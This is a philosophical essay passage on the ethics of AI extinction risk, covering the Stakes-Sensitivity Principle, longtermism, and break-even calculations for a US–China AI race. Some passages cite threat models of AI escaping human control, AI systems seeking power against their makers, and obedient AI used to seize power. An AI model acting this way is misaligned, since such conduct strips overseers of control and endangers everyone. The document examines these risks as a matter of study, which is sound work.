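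The name is unfortunate because Compton probably never calculated a probability. The comparison also makes the task look easier than it is. The physicists of 1945 knew which reaction to fear and which forces would oppose it, and could put limits on both. Researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and informed guesses range widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that one senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

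The exercise still has some value, because a possible flaw in the argument matters much less for a risk this large than it did for Trinity. Suppose there is an even chance that Tegmark's reasoning is unsound, and that if it is, the probability of losing control is only 1 per cent. The overall probability is still about 45 per cent. Someone who distrusts his model has good reason to lower the estimate, but would need to be almost certain that he is wrong to bring it anywhere near three in a million.

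The constant also can't just be multiplied by the world's population, because losing control of an AI system need not kill everyone. A company would have to estimate separately how many people would die if it happened. It would also be estimating the danger of its own product, under pressure from commercial rivals and with the same temptation to find it safe that Ord sees at Los Alamos. Agreement between several companies would be weak evidence if they all used similar methods and all wanted a low number. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system, which would give a company that can't calculate its Compton constant a reason to wait.

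## The principle that very high stakes override permissions

Threshold deontologists hold that a government's permission to put its own citizens first ends when enough is at stake. It's less clear whether a great many small losses could together be enough, or whether only large losses to particular people could. Philosophers also dispute whether people who will never be born lose anything.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) propose that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose an option close to the best available, provided that no serious constraint forbids it and any permissions involved are comparatively minor. Richard Yetter Chappell defends this idea in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* and calls it the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle.

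### From what is best to what one ought to do

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend it first as a claim about value. They estimate that 10¹⁴ people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and far more if it settles other planets. They also suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If the catastrophe would prevent all 10¹⁴ of those lives, the spending would save a billion lives on average. The same money spent on mosquito nets, at about $4,000 per life, would save 250,000.

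A deontologist can accept these figures and still deny that anyone must spend the money on AI safety, because people are often permitted to do less good than they could. Greaves and MacAskill answer this objection with the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle. They argue that when a society decides how to spend its resources, the stakes are enormous, the best option infringes no serious constraint, and the sacrifices are modest. They conclude that society ought to do close to the best it can for the far future.

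The principle is compatible with absolutism, since it doesn't apply when an action would violate a serious constraint. Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture may always be wrong, and that parents may always be permitted to save their own child. They support the principle largely with examples of emergencies. In wartime, people plausibly lose the permission to buy luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid serious danger. They also cite Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality is more consequentialist than private morality, and suggest that this is partly because government decisions usually have higher stakes.

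### What the principle implies for favouring compatriots

Suppose a government runs a research programme that makes its citizens richer but has some chance of killing everyone on Earth. A pause would infringe nobody's rights and would cost the citizens only some extra income. If pausing is close to the best option, the principle requires it, and the government can't refuse on the grounds that it may put compatriots first. If a pause would expose the country to conquest, the principle doesn't apply, because avoiding conquest isn't a minor interest. The principle then leaves open whether the government may still put compatriots first.

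How far the principle limits national partiality depends on what "comparatively minor" means. If it means minor compared with 10¹⁴ future lives, even the destruction of a nation is minor, and no national interest could justify choosing less than the best. Greaves and MacAskill seem to mean something milder, since they say that the sacrifices they discuss are nowhere near as large as those that an absolute or nearly absolute permission might let someone refuse. On this reading, a state may still claim permission to protect its people's lives, but not to make its people richer or to win prestige.

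Even the milder reading is more demanding than an ordinary threshold on permissions, such as the one Brennan defends. Under an ordinary threshold, a government that has paused the dangerous programme can again favour its own citizens in the hospital budget. Under the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle, the hospital budget might itself be a high-stakes decision, because that money could reduce the risk of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be a cap on how much morality can demand, but think that rich societies are nowhere near it.

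### Many small losses

In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen argues against an earlier and stronger version of the principle. If "high stakes" simply means high enough to outweigh the permissions and constraints involved, the principle is true by definition and gives no guidance. If it means that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks a case from T. M. Scanlon refutes it. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers are enjoying the match.

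The case is equally awkward for Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 version of the principle. Every viewer's enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers the total exceeds the harm to Jones. The rescuer would infringe no obvious constraint by leaving him there, and has no personal interest in the outcome. The principle therefore implies that the match ought to continue. Even someone who doubts that there is a duty to free Jones can object to this, because freeing him is surely at least permissible.

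A defender could deny that letting the match continue is ever the better outcome. Mogensen replies that sparing a large group a pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than sparing Jones, that sparing a much larger group a still milder pain is better again, and so on until the harm is only missing a football match. If each outcome is better than the one before, then with enough viewers, letting the match continue is better than sparing Jones.

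He doesn't think duties are transitive in this way. One ought to divert a train onto one person rather than let it kill five. One also ought to let it kill the five rather than push that person in front of it, even though she would survive with terrible injuries. But it isn't true that one ought to divert the train onto her rather than push her, since she would be better off injured than dead. The series can therefore show which outcome is best without showing what the rescuer must do.

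Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, can expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet some of these people clearly have a duty to act. Heikkinen (2022) points out in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that voting doesn't normally mean leaving someone to die. Many philosophers hold that small benefits count until they compete with a much larger claim. On their view, ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

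Heikkinen thinks the principle is appealing because of examples in which each person saved has as much to lose as the victim, such as killing one person to save thousands. The principle looks much worse when the example is letting one person die to prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe.

This is a good reason to restrict the principle to large losses, and to let numbers count only among losses of roughly similar size. A government could then save one citizen's life rather than spare a billion foreigners a headache, but it might have to save a thousand foreigners' lives rather than one citizen's.

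### Chappell's defence

Chappell mainly answers Charlotte Unruh, who criticises the principle in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Unruh holds that deontologists can deny any general duty to make things go best. On this view, people must help others often enough but may choose whom to help, even when choosing the best option would require little sacrifice. A state could defend national partiality in the same way, by saying that it already helps plenty of its own people.

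Chappell imagines someone whose finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to lift the finger and explain that the rescue wouldn't advance the cause of music. In a second version, another button supports the arts, and only the button pressed first will work. Some people may think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the life-saving button would prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is indecent again.

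The same is true if the second button saves a compatriot. A person may be permitted to press it instead of saving one foreigner, but surely not instead of preventing a genocide abroad. This is a strong argument against unlimited latitude, but it doesn't answer Mogensen, because the victims of a genocide suffer some of the largest losses anyone can.

When a commenter raised the problem of adding up small benefits, Chappell replied that it seems plausible to prefer the outcome with the larger total, and incoherent to think one ought to do something while hoping to fail. Chappell's paradox about constraints relies on a similar link between duty and preference, and a deontologist can reject that link here too. She could also deny that onlookers should prefer the larger total, since few people watching the match would hope that Jones stayed where he was.

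Chappell also suggests that the "ought" in the principle needn't express a duty. Good people aim to do more than the minimum required of them, so the principle could describe what they would choose. This reading is plausible, but it leaves national partiality intact. A government could agree that a better government would pause its programme and still insist that it is permitted to continue.

### Tiny risks to each of many people

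A tiny chance of death may not count as a large loss, even though death itself does. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a philanthropist who can fund either a treatment that would almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI safety research. The research would cut a country's risk of an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The catastrophe would kill all 100 million inhabitants, so the research would save 50 lives on average. Curran argues that people who refuse to add up trivial claims should fund the treatment, because the research gives each inhabitant only a one in two million chance of being saved.

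If the inhabitants faced independent risks, the research would save about 50 of them, and Arthur could point to the deaths it prevented when he justified himself to the patients. But this catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so he can be almost certain that the research will save nobody.

To decide which risks are too small to count, Curran asks what risks a person would have to accept to save someone else. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road and has a very small chance of being killed by a car if he crosses. He must cross anyway, so a claim to avoid that much risk doesn't count against a claim to be saved from death. Larger risks seem to count. If Harry had a one in twenty chance of dying, most people would think he was allowed to stay where he was. A policy that added 5 per cent to everyone's chance of death would therefore give eight billion people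 claims that could be added together.

The argument is stronger when the risk to each person is tiny, as it was at Trinity by Buck's figure of three in a million. An American soldier waiting to invade Japan faced a much larger risk than the test posed to a farmer in India, so by this reasoning the soldier's claim would take priority no matter how many farmers there were.

That is hard to accept as a rule for governments because, like the individualist view of the two skiers, it ignores how many people share a risk. Mogensen himself rejects giving one identified person absolute priority over any number of small chances of saving others. That priority would require a government to treat a single patient instead of running a vaccination campaign that would save millions. Curran accepts that her argument might count against the restrictions on adding claims, and suggests that perhaps no consistent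 theory can both keep those restrictions and let people attend to catastrophic risks.

A threshold deontologist could try to multiply deaths by their probability while refusing to weigh headaches against deaths. This compromise isn't entirely stable. Greaves and MacAskill note that people accept about a one in a million risk of death when they drive 500 miles for a holiday. A billion such trips would kill about a thousand people, yet few would forbid them. But drivers choose this risk for themselves, unlike foreigners endangered by another country's programme.

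### Eight billion deaths and the generations that would never exist

A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would cause about eight billion deaths and prevent all later generations from existing. If there would otherwise have been 10¹⁴ future people, the deaths would make up less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the lives lost. But the two losses differ in kind. Each of the eight billion would lose the rest of their life, and can object now to a policy that endangers it. The future people would never exist, so they would lose nothing.

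Counting them would make the harm at stake, *H*, much larger, so a far smaller risk would reach the threshold *T*.

The difference is clearest when we compare killing everyone with killing 99 per cent of people. If only deaths count, killing everyone is about 1 per cent worse. If later generations count equally and the survivors would rebuild, it is more than 12,000 times as bad. City Journal's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* reports the philosopher Kieran Setiya's view that it's natural to think the two events almost equally bad. This intuition fits a concern with losses to individuals, but it's weak evidence, because someone picturing billions of deaths may not be thinking about the following centuries.

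Heikkinen grants that coming into existence may benefit a person, but considers it a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. Someone who wouldn't leave Jones to suffer for the sake of a football audience could then view the generations who would never exist in the same way, as a huge number of people who would each gain only moderately. The deaths of people already alive are different, because few claims are stronger than a claim not to be killed.

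### The non-identity problem

Who exists in the future depends on who has children together and when. A large national programme changes where people work and whom they meet, so after several generations it may have changed the identity of almost everyone. Suppose it leaves the world of 2200 poorer but still a good place to live. The people living then can't complain that the programme made them worse off, since without it they would not have existed. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for somebody, as the person-affecting view holds, it's hard to explain how the government wronged anyone, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

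According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many moral philosophers responded to the problem by giving up the person-affecting view. Some of the alternatives lead to the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to argue that unborn people matter anyway. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people who don't yet exist, and any climate policy will change which people are born, but governments clearly ought to act.

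That is convincing about whoever will be alive in 2200, but it doesn't settle how bad extinction is. *Future generations* (Parfit, 1982) separates choices that affect who will exist from choices that affect how many people will. A government deciding on climate policy can compare worse lives with better ones, but after extinction there are no lives to compare. One could consistently believe that a government must leave a decent world to the next generation but has no duty to ensure that a next generation exists.

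### Reasons that permit without requiring

Mogensen doubts that there is a duty even to choose better lives over worse ones. In his example, if Hiroko conceives now, while she has an infection, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes for the sake of argument that blindness makes a life go worse, and agrees that it would be better to wait. But she would be permitted to have the blind child if the alternative were no child, and to have no child if the alternative were the sighted one. He argues that it would be surprising if she were nevertheless forbidden to have the blind child instead of the sighted one.

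He extends this to the vast numbers in the longtermist argument by reasoning that if Hiroko may make this choice once, she may make it repeatedly, until the difference in value is as large as one likes. This step is doubtful. It can be sensible for Tenenbaum's cyclist to ride through heavy traffic once, but not daily for ten years, and a threshold deontologist would expect a permission to end as the losses accumulate.

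Mogensen also explains the verdict with a theory that doesn't depend on repetition. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require one. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a possible person can justify creating them but can never require it. This explains why a couple may have a child despite the burden on others, but don't have to. He adds a version on which the misery of a possible person creates a duty not to have the child.

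If people can avoid creating a miserable life for the sake of the person who would have lived it, Chappell sees no principled reason why they can't also create a happy life for the sake of the person who would live it. This shows that concern for possible people needn't be abstract, but it doesn't show that such concern can impose a duty.

On the Non-Requiring View, 10¹⁴ happy lives that might never begin could not end a state's permission to favour its citizens, because only a requirement can end a permission. Oddly, those lives could still help justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. A government that expected its programme to bring about those lives could cite them as a reason to endanger people now alive, but the people endangered could not cite them as a reason for the government to stop.

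A deontologist who accepts the view should therefore deny that possible happiness can justify killing existing people. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that strong longtermism would justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror, partly because there is almost always another way to do about as much good.

### Which verdicts depend on future people

Suppose a state's permission to favour its citizens ends when the expected harm of its policy reaches some number of lives. The table gives the probability of extinction at which the permission ends, first counting only the eight billion people now alive and then also counting 10¹⁴ future people equally.

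| Threshold in expected lives lost | Counting people now alive | Also counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | 1 in 1 million |

If a policy adds a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths among people now alive are 160 million, which is above every threshold in the table. Someone who rejects longtermism and denies that never existing harms anyone could still conclude that the state may not run this risk to make its citizens richer.

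When the risk is much smaller, whether a permission holds can depend on whether future people are counted. Using Buck's figure for the risk, the Trinity test carried 6,900 expected deaths among people then alive, or about 300 million expected lives lost with 10¹⁴ future people included. If the threshold is a million, the risk overrides the permission only if future people are counted.

Counting future people can also reverse the ranking of two dangerous policies. Suppose one has a 2 per cent chance of killing 99 per cent of people, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Among people now alive, the first policy has about 158 million expected deaths and the second has 80 million, so the second is better. If future people count and the survivors of the first catastrophe would rebuild, the second policy is far worse, because its expected loss rises by a trillion lives.

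Extinction could also happen without killing anyone, for example if a programme made everyone infertile. People now alive would still have a serious complaint, since many want children or care about what happens after their deaths. But judging this worse than a plague that killed half the world would probably require counting the people who would never be born.

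## The US–China AI race: how much risk to foreigners national priority can justify

On almost any plausible threshold, a state would no longer be permitted to favour its citizens if doing so carried a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. It's harder to say whether the United States and China are both racing to develop AI, and whether such a race adds a risk of that size.

### What Washington and Beijing say and do

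American officials openly describe a race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than that, but the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence".

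Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Around their Washington summit in September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The White House then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to raise, or what each side would have to tell the other.

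In Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. But the next day Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

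Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The best chip these firms can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the second tier of the company's range. The United States is therefore trying to stay ahead while it negotiates a few rules about weapons and accidents.

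### Whether China is racing

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down.

The claim about China is doubtful. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. By that definition, they thought in July 2025 that nobody was racing yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

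Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China in October 2026. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some American technology companies exaggerate the threat because they would profit from a race. Osaji (2026) writes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing wants AI that is cheap, exportable and free to download, because it expects influence to depend both on who uses a country's systems and on who has the most powerful one. VandeHei (2026) describes officials in *Inside China's mind on AI* who care most about wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

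Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that another developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. He also describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The article said that AI might then threaten human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown.

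These companies clearly want more capable AI, but their plans don't amount to a national decision to win the race regardless of the danger. The public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese government programme. For now, though, "China won't slow down" is an assumption, and American policy could help to make it true. An American race adds less risk if China is already committed to racing, because much of the danger will then exist whatever Washington does. If China isn't committed, American restraint could prevent the race.

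### Estimates of catastrophic risk

Most estimates of AI risk come from surveys of experts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of that magnitude. In an earlier survey, experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

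These are personal judgments, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Researchers who know how to build a system may also have no special skill at predicting how society will use it. The 2023 survey is already old for this field. Its respondents expected an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues report that the forecast dates have since moved much closer. More recent figures, such as Tegmark's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of losing control, come from individuals.

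Sceptics doubt the intelligence explosion behind such forecasts. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that it requires implausible assumptions about growth, partly because improvements tend to become harder to find as a field advances. Rendall and colleagues say his paper may be among the strongest arguments against the idea, but they think the early stages of an explosion may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. The agents' work is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but Thorstad could accept this and still expect each further gain to take more effort than the last.

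His argument weakens the case for racing as well as the case for fear. A country that reached AGI a few months early would gain an overwhelming lead only if progress then sped up greatly. An official who dismisses the danger because she expects slow progress should also expect her country to gain less from getting there first.

The political scientist James Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That's a fair reply to anyone who puts the risk at zero, but it doesn't support any particular estimate above zero. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that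 such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

### How much of the risk comes from racing

The break-even calculation below requires the added risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if a state races minus the probability if it doesn't. Surveys of total risk don't provide this figure. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent when the United States doesn't race, and racing increases that chance by a tenth, the added risk is half a percentage point. If racing doubles the chance, the added risk is five percentage points.

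Roussel and colleagues assume in their model of a race to superintelligence that racing adds 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses makes the technology perfectly safe if it wins, while one that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this figure on the expert surveys, which asked about AI in general and not about the difference racing makes. They are therefore using an estimate of total risk as the added risk, and the two are equal only if a pause removes all the danger.

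Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no figure but explain why the added risk could be substantial. Suppose racing doubles the speed of progress. Researchers then have half as long to use and study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Many safety methods are also useful only if developers can stop when they find a problem. A test showing that a model is dangerous does little good if the developer releases it anyway for fear of falling behind.

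They list several other catastrophes that racing makes more likely and that technical work on keeping AI obedient wouldn't prevent. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to avoid falling behind. Rapid disruption could cause institutions to collapse one after another, or people could gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing so. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time to agree on, and a race shortens the time available.

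Other arguments suggest that racing adds less risk, or even reduces it. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slower progress would delay safety too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on making its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead in this way. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims. On balance, these arguments suggest that racing adds to the risk, but the increase could be a fraction of a percentage point or ten points.

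### What risk the public would accept

Many Americans are worried about AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent believe that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, 61 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity. A YouGov poll the same year found that 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

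The 64 per cent figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two members of Roussel's team. That is a reason to look for confirmation from other pollsters, though the other results point the same way. A more serious limitation is that these polls don't show the highest risk people would tolerate. Someone who wants superintelligence to be "demonstrably safe" may mean a chance of disaster below one in a million or below one in a hundred, and might accept a higher risk if the alternative were a Chinese victory.

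Even if we knew exactly how much risk of an AI catastrophe Americans would accept, we would know only what they accept for themselves. People in Nigeria and Brazil would face the same catastrophe with a smaller share of the expected benefits, and they don't vote in American elections.

### A break-even calculation

Although nobody knows the added risk, one can work out how large it would have to be for a given degree of partiality to stop justifying a race. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that racing would save *B* lives among a country's own *N* citizens and add a probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills everyone, including *F* foreigners. The government gives each citizen's life *k* times the ordinary weight, and gives deaths it inflicts on foreigners *m* times the ordinary weight. The net expected gain to citizens is *B* − *pN*, and the expected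 loss to foreigners is *pF*. Racing breaks even when the two are equal after weighting:

*k(B − pN) = mpF, so p = kB / (kN + mF).*

For the United States, *N* is about 340 million and *F* about 7.9 billion. Let *B* be 10 million, roughly the number of Americans who die in three years. Racing might save that many if it brought forward very large advances in medicine. The table gives the highest added risk at which racing is still worthwhile.

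| Weight on citizens (*k*) | Weight on harm inflicted on foreigners (*m*) | Break-even added risk | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12% | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9% | 1 in 110 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.013% | 1 in 7,900 |
| No limit | Any fixed value | 2.9% | 1 in 34 |

Only the ratio of *m* to *k* affects the result. A government that counts each citizen ten times and each foreigner it kills a hundred times reaches the same answer as one that counts each citizen once and each foreigner it kills ten times. A strong enough constraint against killing can therefore offset a great deal of national partiality.

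The last row gives the highest added risk that partiality can justify, 2.9 per cent. At that level, racing is expected to kill 10 million citizens, as many as it saves. Above it, even a government that cared nothing for foreigners would have no reason to race, because racing would be expected to kill more of its own citizens than it saved.

If the added risk were 15 per cent, racing would kill an average of 51 million Americans and nearly 1.2 billion foreigners to save 10 million Americans. An added risk of half a percentage point would still be too high for an impartial government, and far too high for one that gives great weight to the deaths it causes. But a government that counts each citizen as ten foreigners, and gives no extra weight to the foreign deaths it causes, would go ahead.

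That combination of weights is hard to defend, because a government that races helps to create the danger, and McMahan and Miller allow little or no partiality when a government harms foreigners. Someone who thinks the constraint covers only intended killing could keep *m* at 1, since no government intends the catastrophe. They would still need an argument for giving citizens a weight of ten. The defensible limit is therefore at most 0.12 per cent, and lower if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

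The formula also favours the government by subtracting citizens' deaths from the lives saved one for one, as if a state could kill some of its people to save an equal number of others. An elected government may have some authority to take risks on its citizens' behalf, but children and the many people who voted against it haven't agreed to this risk. If *m* also applied to citizens, the figure in the third row of the table would fall from 0.013 to 0.009 per cent, and the upper limit, with *m* still at 100, would fall from 2.9 to 0.029 per cent.

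### Smaller catastrophes and benefits to foreigners

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as anything that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, so it need not kill everyone. If a disaster killed 100 million people, spread evenly across the world, about 4 million of the dead would be American. The impartial limit would then rise from 0.12 to 10 per cent. The upper limit would disappear, because a race that saved 10 million citizens would benefit Americans on average even if it were certain to cause the disaster.

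A government that cared only about its citizens could therefore have good reason to cause a moderate global disaster but not to risk extinction. Foreigners most need the protection of a constraint against such moderate disasters. With a weight of ten on citizens and a hundred on foreign deaths, the limit on acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. Without the extra weight on foreign deaths, it is 73 per cent.

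Foreigners could also gain from a race. If American AI produced a cure for cancer, people in Nigeria and Brazil would presumably get it eventually. Let *G* be the number of foreign lives that racing saves. The break-even risk becomes:

*p = (kB + G) / (kN + mF).*

If foreigners gained as much per head as Americans, *G* would be about 232 million. With *m* at 1, the limit would then be 2.9 per cent for every value of *k*, because when everyone has the same chance of gaining and the same chance of dying, it makes no difference whose lives the government favours. With *k* at 10 and *m* at 100, the limit would be only about 0.04 per cent, because a benefit to foreigners doesn't automatically entitle a government to endanger them. Similarly, a doctor can't perform a risky operation on a patient who hasn't agreed to it, even if it would probably help him.

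*G* includes only lives that would be lost without the race. If a slower programme would produce the same cure five years later, racing saves only the people who would die in those five years. The winner might also refuse to share the benefits. The usual aim of a race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all others. People under that domination could lose more than they gained in medicine, which could make *G* negative. A country that publishes its models for anyone to use can more plausibly claim to benefit foreigners, although it also gives dangerous systems to people who might misuse them.

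### How a threshold differs from a weight

In the formula, a larger benefit to citizens always justifies a larger risk. If *B* doubles, so does every limit in the table. If the permission has a true threshold, the limit stays the same however much citizens would gain. Suppose a state may favour its citizens until its policy is expected to kill a million foreigners. With 7.9 billion foreigners at risk, the policy reaches that threshold at an added risk of 0.013 per cent, or one in 7,900.

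Beyond that point, the government has to count everyone equally and can no longer give its own citizens a weight of ten. It may still race if racing is impartially worthwhile, which in the example allows a risk of up to 0.12 per cent, but it cannot justify the 0.9 per cent in the table. Under weights alone, the justification for racing weakens gradually as the risk grows, whereas under a threshold the government loses its permission to favour its own citizens at a particular point. The threshold of a million is as open to Ellis's charge of arbitrariness as any other, but so is a weight of ten.

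If the constraint against endangering foreigners has a ratio as its threshold, such as 50 lives saved for each person killed, it works just like a weight of *m* = 50. With no extra weight on citizens, the highest acceptable added risk is one in 39,500.

A constraint can also limit which benefits count. Suppose that racing saved no lives but made each American $10,000 richer, and that the government valued a life at $10 million. The total gain would be worth 340,000 lives, and the formula alone would treat it like any other value of *B*. Brennan's limits on small benefits would exclude the whole gain, so a threshold deontologist who accepts them must ask how much of the promised benefit is deaths prevented and how much is higher incomes. Supporters of an AI race rarely separate the two.

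Each of these figures is a harm multiplied by its probability, the approach that works best for Trinity. A deontologist who ignored probabilities below some cut-off could allow the race if the added risk was small enough, but she would then have to watch for governments that split a programme into many steps, each with a risk below the cut-off.

### When nobody can estimate the added risk

A government only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the limit, and it can often judge that while still uncertain about the danger. Suppose an adviser thinks that racing probably adds no risk, but that it adds ten percentage points if the pessimists are right. If she gives the pessimists a 10 per cent chance of being right, the added risk is 1 per cent, which is above every limit in the table except the last. The added risk would fall below the impartial limit of 0.12 per cent only if she gave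 them less than about a 1.2 per cent chance. If she gave them more than a 29 per cent chance, she should oppose racing even for selfish reasons.

Moderate scepticism about AI risk therefore helps supporters of a race less than they might expect. Thorstad may well be right about growth, but an adviser would have to be nearly certain of that, and nearly certain that none of the other dangers was serious, to bring the estimated risk down to the impartial limit of 0.12 per cent. This conclusion depends on the pessimists' figure of ten percentage points. If their figure were half a point, an adviser could give them a 20 per cent chance of being right and still stay within the limit.

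Some people would object that multiplying two guesses still gives only a guess. If *p* is unknowable, though, they can't use the formula to justify racing either, and they need some other way to decide. Their objection also applies to the estimated benefit of 10 million lives saved, which is a guess too.

The constraint gives a reason to put the burden of proof on the government that wants to race. A company that plans to build a chemical plant next to a village has to show that the plant is safe, and foreigners have less control over an American AI programme than villagers have over a local plant. A government therefore can't justify racing by pointing out that nobody knows how large the risk to foreigners is. The presumption against racing isn't absolute, because holding back might also expose people to a danger that nobody can measure, especially if a hostile rival would win.

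It can also look for steps that are worthwhile whatever the value of *p*. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share AI safety research, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons harder. The new channel for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose if the two governments agree on what they must report.

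### Whether racing defeats a state's own interest

Above the upper limit of 2.9 per cent, racing harms even the people it is meant to benefit. Several writers think the real race is already past such a point. If they are right, much of the dispute about partiality is unnecessary, because a government should refuse to race however little it cares about foreigners.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue this by revising the payoffs in a simple game where two states each choose whether to race. Each outcome has a payoff for the state that is choosing, and they ask readers to take only the order of these payoffs seriously.

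| Outcome | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after both revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. To account for the added risk of catastrophe, the revision lowers the payoff when both race. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival that falls behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. In the break-even formula, this amounts to a higher *p* and a lower *B* than supporters assume.

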